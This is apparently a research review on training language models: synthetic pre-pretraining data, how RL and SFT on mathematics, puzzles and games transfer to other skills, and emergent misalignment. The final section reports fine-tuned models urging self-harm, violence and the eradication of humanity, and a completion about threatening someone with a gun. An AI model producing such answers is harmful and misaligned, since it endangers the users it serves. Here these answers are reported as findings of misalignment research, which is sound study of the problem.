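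Variation between runs can hide an effect this small. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages with two tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens), running each setting three times. For their smallest models, training on brackets helped in all three runs in 20 of the 48 settings, hurt in all three in 6, and had mixed effects in the other 22. If each run were equally likely to help or hurt, about 6 settings would show three gains by chance, so the average benefit is probably real. In English, brackets helped in all three runs in 7 of the 8 settings.

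The tokeniser mattered a great deal. One gave consistent gains in 15 of 24 settings and the other in only 5. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and the less successful tokeniser split these numbers into digits.

### Automata with a hidden rule

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all update at once, each by the same rule based on its neighbours. For example, in a ring of five cells, the rule might be that a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Starting from 00100, the next states are 01010 and 10001. An observer who works out the rule from these states can predict that the next one is 11011.

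*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 12 × 12 grids with ten possible states per cell. A tiny neural network with fixed random weights serves as the rule, computing each cell's next state from the 3 × 3 block around it. Each 2 × 2 block of cells becomes one of 10,000 tokens, so a grid takes 36 tokens plus two that mark its start and end. To remove the most predictable sequences, the researchers kept only those that a standard compression program could not shrink to half their size.

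The rule is a latent variable, like the board in Othello. Every sequence has a new rule, so the network cannot memorise it during training and has to infer it from the earlier grids in the sequence.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters that first trained on 164 million tokens of automata reached a *perplexity* of 13.82 on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 14.66 without a first phase, 14.36 after brackets and 14.69 after extra web text. In models of the same size, the automata also lowered perplexity on mathematics and code by 4–5%. In a model with 3 billion parameters, they lowered perplexity on web text by up to 6%.

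Training on automata first worked better than training on ordinary text first. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the main training run already had 9 billion tokens of text and another 164 million could add little. Lee and colleagues also tried 1.6 billion tokens of text, and automata still did 5% better. But they ran the text control as a separate phase and reset the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) before the main run. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset worsens the final loss of a text control, so the comparison probably understates the value of extra text.

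Benchmark gains were uneven. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts per question. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of reasoning tasks, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one.

### Music, grammars and proteins

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) compared several sources of initial training data under the same conditions. They trained small GPT-2 models on piano music, artificial grammars, one-dimensional automata, protein sequences or random numbers, then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese.

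Of the non-language sources, music and the grammars lowered the loss on text most, followed by automata with 16 states per cell. Automata with 256 states, which behave more noisily, gave an early advantage that later vanished. Proteins and random numbers helped only modestly. English Wikipedia articles lowered the loss far more than any of these, even though English was only a third of the later training.

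Training on proteins or random numbers barely changed the attention weights, so the networks had probably learned little that could transfer. This may explain why proteins helped so little. Protein structure could still be useful for language, but a small network may fail to find it in single sequences, read one amino acid at a time.

Across the sources, the less the weights changed during language training, the more the loss improved (correlation 0.96). But lower loss did not reliably bring better results on language benchmarks. Without fine-tuning, extra English text raised test scores by 1.2 percentage points, while the best automata raised them by 0.4, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

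### Gains on multi-step questions

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, found the reverse pattern, in which abstract pretraining improved answers without lowering the loss. They first trained the network to simulate a stack, a memory that allows only the newest item to be removed. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", the stack holds A and C, and the network has to output both.

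They then trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on text and fine-tuned them on questions that need several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The stack phase raised the score on one benchmark, MuSiQue, by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer. It helped consistently on questions where each step depends on the previous answer, but not on those where the model has to compare or combine independent facts.

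Replacing the stack with a queue, which removes the oldest item first, eliminated the benefit, even though the input sequences were the same and the later loss on text was similar. A queue always ends up holding the most recently added items, so a network can find them by counting removals and copying the end of the list. A stack requires the network to match each removal to a particular earlier addition, as with nested brackets. This difference probably explains why only the stack helps with chains of dependent steps.

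### Attention patterns or better starting weights

The network most plausibly carries over attention patterns for finding and copying earlier tokens. In a sequence such as "A B … A", an *induction head* at the second A attends to the token after the first A and predicts B. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads with this pattern after automata training as in untrained networks. Training on text also builds such heads, so automata training may only help the network form them sooner. When Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network before the text phase, resetting the attention weights hurt performance the most.

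Hu and colleagues found related evidence for brackets. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the whole network on text, and then disabled the other heads. The network predicted text better than it did when they disabled a random half of the heads.

A simpler possibility is that the first phase merely gives the weights more suitable sizes. Several controls separate this from learned structure.

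| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings before text (Hu and colleagues) | Any first phase helps | Higher loss than with no first phase |
| Strings with the same statistics as brackets for runs of up to three tokens (Hu and colleagues) | Token frequencies are enough | Less benefit than real brackets |
| Starting weights with simple statistics copied from automata training (Lee and colleagues) | Weight sizes are enough | Perplexity of 17.77, compared with 16.32 for the trained weights and 17.83 for ordinary random ones |
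| Stack-trained weights, shuffled (Shinnick and colleagues) | Weight sizes are enough | Some benefit on an artificial multi-step task, but much less than the intact weights |

These controls are good evidence that the networks learn more than suitable weight sizes, but they do not show that the ordinary starting weights were a fair baseline. Stern and colleagues reproduced the automata result, with 5.4% lower perplexity. They then changed the scale of the random starting values for the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. This improved the model without automata training by 9.0% and left no measurable difference between it and the model with automata training.

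The two sets of findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues replace the embeddings with new random ones before the text phase, so a control that copies the other layers' weights would not correct a poor embedding scale. Automata training may have made those layers better at coping with that scale. Stern and colleagues did not retune the amount of automata data for the new scale, so a better amount might restore some of the benefit, but most of the original gain seems to have depended on a weak baseline.

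### What survives training on text

Stern and colleagues also measured how well networks still predicted brackets, automata and code after their training switched to text. In all three cases the networks began to forget at once, and their loss on the earlier data rose progressively. When 5% of every batch came from the earlier source throughout training, they retained and improved the skill, but their predictions of text did not improve significantly overall.

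A network that is no longer trained on brackets doesn't need to predict them, so it could forget the symbols but keep the attention patterns. Stern and colleagues reply that the loss also rose for code, even though most code tokens still occur in text. This shows that the network loses some of what it learned specifically about code, but not that it loses every useful pattern. The attention heads that Hu and colleagues tested still mattered after text training, although they may have had a different function by then.

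Shinnick and colleagues used multi-step questions to test directly whether the benefit lasts. Models that began with the stack task did better at every checkpoint over 2.7 billion tokens of text. Stack training in the middle of the text phase helped less, and stack training after it did not help. This is stronger evidence for a lasting benefit than forgetting is against one, because it measures the benefit itself, but it covers only small models and one type of task.

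Hu and colleagues had reported that training on brackets before language improved judgements of grammar. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) questioned this after testing larger models in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They combined three model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with four text mixtures. The gain in grammar was larger than its fluctuation during training in only one of the 12 combinations. Recall of a word list from earlier in the text improved in all 12, and in 7 of them by more than the fluctuation.

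At 3 billion parameters, training first on brackets raised the average score on ten general benchmarks by 1.3 points, and training first on automata raised it by 1.2. Training first on removing duplicates from a list lowered it by 7.2. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the helpful tasks require finding a specific earlier position, while removing duplicates only requires a record of which tokens have appeared. This explanation seems incomplete, because the failed queue task also requires a network to copy from specific positions when it lists a queue's contents.

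### How much the first phase is worth

A developer with plenty of text would probably gain about one point on general benchmarks, or perhaps nothing. The best evidence for a gain comes from the longest runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues. After 100 billion tokens of text, 3-billion-parameter models that had first trained on brackets were still 1.2 to 1.6 points ahead, and a 7-billion-parameter model was ahead by 0.6 points on average. An equally long first phase on ordinary text gave the smaller models almost no gain, so extra training steps cannot explain the advantage.

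One of the 3-billion-parameter models trained on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while its counterpart without brackets scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues say the bracket training therefore led to the model needing at least 21 billion fewer tokens, for about 1% more computing. That claim rests on a difference of 0.3 points, and the team did not try other starting weights for the baseline, the change that removed the gain from automata training.

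Stern and colleagues found no such advantage when both approaches used the same amount of compute. For a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, using 1% of the tokens for brackets or automata improved neither the loss on text nor the average benchmark score. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating that text lowered the loss more than using part of the compute for artificial data.

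Artificial data did help when added to a very small text budget. In a model with 336 million parameters, brackets and automata both lowered the loss when the text phase had 50 or 100 million tokens, even compared with the best starting weights. The benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. The method is therefore most promising for languages with little written text, but results in Albanian, Czech and Finnish were mixed, so even for such languages a developer would need several runs to know whether it had worked.

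## Training on mathematics, puzzles and games: gains, null results and losses

Training on brackets or automata happens before a network is trained on language, when it has no skills to lose. Developers more often specialise a model after pretraining, when new training can damage the many skills it already has. They usually train it on mathematics, code or logic puzzles, because a program can check the answers.

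### How imitation and reward change a model

SFT trains a model on example answers, often from a stronger model called the teacher. For a question x with the example answer y, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

so every token of the example becomes more probable, including tokens the model would almost never have written.

RL uses the model's own attempts. In GRPO, the most common version in these studies, the model answers each question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage,

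A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

A simple case shows why imitation (SFT) can overwrite more than reinforcement learning (GRPO). Suppose a model gives the desired answer with probability p and a single other answer the rest of the time. SFT raises the desired answer's internal score with strength 1 − p, while GRPO, averaged over a large group of attempts, raises it with strength √(p(1 − p)). At p = 50%, both strengths are 0.5. At p = 1%, SFT's is 0.99 and GRPO's is only 0.10. A group of 16 attempts would then contain no right answer 85% of the time. SFT therefore makes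 its strongest updates on examples least like what the model would have written, and those updates change weights that other tasks also use.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared how much reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) change a model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with RL and once with SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model. They measured the change in token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. On mathematics questions, it was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after one version of SFT. On instructions unrelated to mathematics, it was 0.019 and 0.283. When they asked for a resignation email, 14 tokens in the RL model's answer differed in rank from the original model's predictions, compared with 158 in an SFT model's answer. The 158 included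 many repetitions of "Wait", a habit from long mathematical reasoning.

### Puzzles and arcade games that help with mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report one of the largest gains from puzzles. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had already learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining and instruction tuning. They trained it on four kinds of grid puzzle, first with SFT on solutions from a DeepSeek model and then with RL. Neither stage included any mathematics problems.

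The table gives scores on two mathematics tests: OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100 problems, and the 2025 AIME, an American competition. In the 32-attempt scores, a problem counts as solved if at least one answer is right.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, 1 attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
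| After puzzle SFT | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After RL with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

The rise from 16% to 36% is large, but with a single attempt the final model still solves only 3.2% of the hard problems. On the AIME, almost all the improvement came from SFT, so imitation is not always harmful. That improvement may be due as much to the teacher as to the puzzles. After SFT, the average answer to a hard mathematics problem contained 19.6 identifiable reasoning steps, up from 2.8, and training on long DeepSeek solutions in some other subject might also have led the model to reason in more steps.

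Ordinary RL narrowed the model's reasoning. It proposed 0.6 tentative ideas per answer instead of 2.0, and backtracked 0.08 times instead of 0.41. Its longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking doubled on average. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once a model usually picks the right approach to the training puzzles, trying alternatives rarely brings a reward. The model is then less able to recover on harder problems, where the first approach often fails.

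The novelty bonus counteracts this by changing the reward for correct answers to

R = r + 0.1z,

where z is higher if the answer contains tokens that the model would have found improbable before RL. It compares each answer only with other correct answers to the same puzzle. The bonus restored backtracking and solved seven more hard problems than ordinary RL. This last step is the least certain part of the result. The two RL models solved 20 problems in common, the one with the bonus solved another 16, and the one without it another 9. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

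Training on games can also help. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to play a two-player version of the arcade game Snake. In each position, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. They tested it on illustrated mathematics questions, geometry diagrams and counting problems about scenes of three-dimensional objects.

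| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Scenes of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| SFT on Snake | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |
| RL on Snake | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| RL on Snake, without reasoning hints | 48.0% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
| RL on Snake, with random moves as the right answers | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |

Training on the same game data raised mathematics scores by 1.7 percentage points under RL and lowered them by almost 10 points under SFT. Most of the RL gain depended on hints in the prompt, which were generated by GPT-4o. One hint was to find the nearest apple by its Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to reach it. Without the hints, the gain was 0.3 points, so the game seems to have helped with mathematics mainly when the prompt included mathematical advice.

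In a second game, the model had to work out how far a three-dimensional object had turned. Training on this game helped more with questions about angles and lengths, while Snake helped more with questions about coordinates. Training on both games raised its average mathematics score to 50.6%, slightly above the 50.1% of MM-Eureka, a model that other researchers had trained with RL on mathematics from the same starting point. Average scores on general visual tests stayed almost the same.

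### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues set out to measure how much of a gain in mathematics carries over to other subjects. Let B be a group of benchmarks and let each score be positive. The average relative gain for the group is

ΔR = (1/|B|) Σ (trained score − original score) / original score,

where the sum runs over the benchmarks in B. The *Transferability Index* is then

TI = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics).

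An index of 50 means scores in the other group rose half as much, in relative terms, as mathematics scores. A negative index means the other group's scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

Huan and colleagues evaluated over 20 openly available reasoning models. Most had a positive index on tests that required reasoning outside mathematics, such as programming and planning. On tests that required little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage, all nine SFT models in the published table had a negative index, from −3 to −166, while five of the six RL models had a positive one.

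These models differ in their starting points as well as their training methods. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which have more skill at following instructions to lose, while all six RL models started from models without that tuning. Pairs of models with the same starting point give better evidence. In the experiment with 47,000 problems, the average score on the tests that need little reasoning rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after RL and fell to 21.1% after SFT. A second pair, with broader training data, showed the same contrast.

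The index can mislead because it divides by the original score. The RL model from that experiment has an index of 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning, but most of this comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that benchmark, the index would still be positive, but only about 15. For tests that need little reasoning, the index would fall from 29 to about 5 without the passage questions.

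Because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, a model can also get a higher index by learning less mathematics. One SFT model, which imitated short answers, improved only slightly in mathematics and has the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5. The RL model scored better on three of the four benchmarks in that group, so the separate scores are more informative than the ratio.

### Null results and losses

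Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with RL on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. They conclude that training on mathematics improves puzzle solving but harms coding. In the model without instruction tuning, training on one set of mathematics problems raised the average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% and lowered the average coding score from 67.5% to 60.6%.

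Most of the puzzle gain came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns. The score rose from 0.3% to 21.5% after mathematics training, but training on code raised it even more, to 31.2%. A jump from near zero after either kind of training suggests that the model had mostly been failing to give its answer in the required form. The instruction-tuned version fell from 31.5% to 29.7% on zebra puzzles after the same mathematics training, but improved from 10.1% to 25.0% on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which are about people who always tell the truth or always lie.

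On coding benchmarks, the score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, so the results don't clearly show a loss of programming skill. Li and colleagues also show that the prompt format can greatly affect scores. One of their puzzle-trained models scored 73.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the format used in its training and 1.8% with another common format.

Some losses are harder to explain away. Training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, lowered the HumanEval coding score to 23.8%. Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the coding average by 22.6 points. Mathematics alone lowered it much less, and puzzles alone raised it. Adding code to the mixture raised the coding average to about 74%, above the original 67.5%, so including some training data for a skill can protect it.

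In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some skills improve after almost any training and others only after practice on those skills. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 examples from one domain at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each test score changed between the first and last training steps.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
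|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points in every case. Logic and puzzle scores rose much more with training in their own domain than with training in any other. The science gains are harder to interpret because the test, GPQA, has four choices per question, so guessing would score 25%. The models began at 8–11%, which suggests that the grader could not read many of their answers. Mathematics training raised the score to 19.6%, which is still below guessing, so that gain is little evidence of better scientific reasoning.

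The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science and then on mathematics dropped from 38.3% to 25.4% on the science test, but it reached 40.8% when trained in the reverse order. The drop shows that RL can cause forgetting, which can be easy to overlook when RL is compared with SFT.

Larger models also suffer such losses. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. All improved on new mathematics problems, but scores in code and science barely rose, and the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training in mathematics may interfere with other reasoning. The smaller models may have had less skill at these puzzles to lose, so the result does not show that larger models are generally more fragile.

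### The same mathematics, opposite effects

Most of these experiments used Qwen models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, with RL for 200 steps on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained both with SFT on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. The table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points, on some of their 18 benchmarks.

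| Test | Qwen, RL | Gemma, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | +11.9 | +2.0 | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 | −19.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −5.3 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | +2.6 | −3.4 | −9.1 | −17.5 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +13.5 | −8.4 | +16.7 | −9.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | +9.3 | −26.8 | −34.0 |
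| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | +41.8 | +26.3 | −10.2 | −50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 | −45.4 |

Fourteen of the 18 benchmarks are outside mathematics. After RL, Qwen improved on eight of these and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight, about as many as one would expect if the directions were unrelated. A few of the changes are tiny, but those in planning, tool use and common sense are larger. Both models also scored lower on two tests of refusing harmful requests, which is a change in general conduct rather than skill.

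Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, so the contrast between them may reflect earlier training as much as model family. Gemma also gained little in mathematics itself, and its score fell slightly on one of the four mathematics benchmarks.

SFT did more damage. Gemma got worse on all 14 outside benchmarks and Qwen on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that solutions from a Qwen teacher suit a Qwen student better, so learning to imitate them disrupts it less. Some of the lower scores probably come from the form of the answers. Both SFT models scored exactly 0% on HaluEval, where guessing yes or no would get about half the questions right. They also scored 0% on a science test that cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, a limit that a model that has learned to reason at length could easily exceed.

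Individual mistakes after RL suggest both bad habits in giving answers and failures of judgement. When asked for facts about axolotls through a software tool, the original Qwen made one correct call. The RL model made the same call, then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, which the grader marked as wrong. In a failure of judgement, the RL model accepted a false statement about which of two magazines appeared first, although it answered in the right format.

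Small effects outside mathematics are unstable even when experiments start from the same model. Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on nearly the same problems, and its instruction-following score rose by 0.8 points and its HaluEval score by 5.0. In the later experiment, these scores fell by 6.6 and 6.7 points. Slight differences between the two teams' training and testing procedures were apparently enough to reverse the effects.

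### Shifting probability between strategies

Cheng and colleagues propose that RL mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. In their mathematical description, the model answers a question x by picking a strategy z, such as solving an equation or checking every case, with probability π(z | x), and then carrying it out. A strategy is *valid* for a question if it can lead to a right answer. RL makes valid strategies more probable on the training questions, and this shift carries over to other questions that the model represents similarly.

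For a new question x′, the model's probabilities after training are

π_new(z | x′) ∝ π_old(z | x′) × Πᵢ [π_new(z | xᵢ) / π_old(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ),

where the product runs over the training questions xᵢ and c(x′, xᵢ) measures how much the model's representations of the two questions overlap. With no overlap the training question has no effect.

Suppose a model has only two strategies, calculating and checking cases. On a training question where only calculating works, RL raises the probability that the model calculates from 50% to 90%, so the odds of calculating rise from 1 to 9. On a new question, the model originally calculates 40% of the time, which is odds of 0.67. If the overlap is 1, these odds also rise ninefold, to 6, and the probability of calculating rises to 86%. If the overlap is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 9^0.5 = 3, to 2, and the probability rises to 67%.

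| Overlap with the training question | Chance of a valid strategy if only calculation works | Chance of a valid strategy if only checking cases works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% → 40% | 60% → 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% → 67% | 60% → 33% |
| 1 | 40% → 86% | 60% → 14% |

The same shift is a gain in the middle column and a loss in the last, so high overlap between two tasks does not guarantee positive transfer. Overlap makes the effect larger, but whether it is positive or negative depends on which strategies are valid.

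The example also shows how one dataset could affect two models differently. Suppose there is a second training question, on which only checking cases works, and RL raises the use of that strategy from 50% to 90%. After training on both questions, one model might represent the new question as similar only to the first, with an overlap of 1, and calculate 86% of the time on it. Another might represent it as similar only to the second, also with an overlap of 1, and calculate 7% of the time. If the new question needs calculation, the first model improves and the second gets worse, although both initially calculated 40% of the time and were trained on the same data.

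Cheng and colleagues use the same framework to explain why SFT forgets more. If a training question has several valid strategies, RL rewards all of them, but SFT reinforces only those the teacher used. A student model that copies a teacher that always calculates may stop checking cases, even on questions where both strategies would have worked. In the theory, RL has this advantage only if training includes at least a slight penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the model ends up using only the valid strategy that was most common at the start. Huan and colleagues set this penalty to zero, and their RL model still retained more than their SFT models, so the theory cannot fully explain the difference.

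There is some direct evidence that mathematics RL changes the strategies a model uses. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics RL, and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, half of the original answers used binary search, and after training all 16 did.

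However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers. These strategies may not be new, since one that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. The questions came from mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, where Qwen generally improved, and did not include tool use or instruction following, where it got worse. The team also did not measure the overlaps or list the valid strategies for each task. The theory can therefore explain a gain or a loss afterwards but cannot yet predict which one a new task will show.

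### New skills or old ones put to use

The training behind these gains may have only drawn out what the models had learned in pretraining, without teaching them anything transferable. Yang and colleagues found a broad improvement in mathematics that fits this explanation. They suggest that Qwen3-4B-Base had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining but few logic puzzles, so almost any RL could improve its mathematics, while getting better at puzzles required training on them.

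Wu and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model that could reproduce many MATH-500 questions from memory. Training it with random rewards raised its score on that benchmark. Yang and colleagues used a later Qwen model and measured mathematics only with MATH-500, so their gains of 18 to 26 points may include some recall of the test. Without a random-reward control, those gains are weak evidence that training on puzzles or science improved mathematical ability.

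Xie and colleagues ran this control by treating random moves in Snake as the correct answers. The average score across all three groups of tests rose only from 49.1% to 49.4%, compared with 62.3% when the model was trained on the true answers. This is good evidence that the content of the game mattered and that RL training time alone was not enough to produce the gain. It does not show that the model learned a new skill, because correct feedback may also be better at drawing out an existing one.

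Controlling for contamination requires problems that cannot have been in the pretraining data. Puzzle training adds no mathematics answers, but a model that reasons for longer may make better use of answers it has already seen. Spiesberger and colleagues found many reworded benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, which makes this possibility relevant to the puzzle result. Maniparambil and colleagues also tested their models on OMEGA, a collection of synthetic mathematics problems. With 32 attempts on its harder problems, the model with the novelty bonus scored 54.5%, compared with 48.5% after SFT alone. This makes recall a less likely explanation for the part of the gain that came from RL.

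Many attempts per problem can show whether the original model was already able to reach the answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 1%, the chance with 32 attempts rises to 28%, even though the original model could already solve the problem occasionally. Maniparambil and colleagues interpret the rise from 16% to 36% as a higher limit on what the model can do. With only 32 attempts, it could equally mean that the model solves problems much more often that it previously solved only rarely.

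Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per question. The table compares Qwen before and after mathematics RL on the 2024 AIME and on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solves.

| Attempts | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | BoxNet, before | BoxNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| 64 | 66.1% | 74.2% | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

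On the AIME, the trained model leads at 64 attempts but trails at 1,024, so a lead at 32 attempts is weak evidence about the limit of what a model can solve. The reversal comes from only two of the 30 problems, one of which the original model solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, so it could easily be chance. On BoxNet, the trained model solves more problems at every number of attempts. This is the best sign in these experiments that mathematics training extended what a model could do on an unrelated task, although the same result could occur if training only made rare existing strategies more common.

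Some changes on individual problems are too large to be due to chance. One programming question asks for a sum over up to 100,000 numbers and needs an efficient method. The original Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, sometimes by sorting the numbers first. After RL on mathematics with 5,000 coding problems added, it failed every time because its programs were too slow. On another programming question, the same training raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 74.

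## Emergent misalignment: narrow fine-tuning that changes general behaviour

Training on mathematics and puzzles mostly changed models' skills, whereas emergent misalignment changes their conduct. The model still understands the question but gives a harmful, hostile or deceptive answer. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026.

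Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. In reply to prompts unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the misalignment also largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the flawed code as material for a security course. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model supplying flawed code without a legitimate reason.

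### How often it happens

Betley and colleagues used another language model to rate the answers for alignment and coherence. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only about 6% were on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked the eight afterwards because they drew out interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of the general rate.

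Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and found that 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The difference was largest when they asked about the model's wishes or what it would do as ruler of the world, and small for everyday questions about boredom or marriage. The model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the model trained on secure code. If it had simply lost its safety training, it should have complied with many more.

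The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on how answers are graded. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. A rate of a few percent therefore means little without a matched control.

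### Twelve open models, two consistent cases

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model on insecure code and secure code, using two random seeds in nearly all cases. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

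A language model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code, for the five models with a significant effect in at least one run.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
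| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with size (p = 0.012), but the sample is small and GPT-4o's size is a third-party estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone could be driving the correlation. Size is also not sufficient, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed only about half the effect of the other version, which is the same size.

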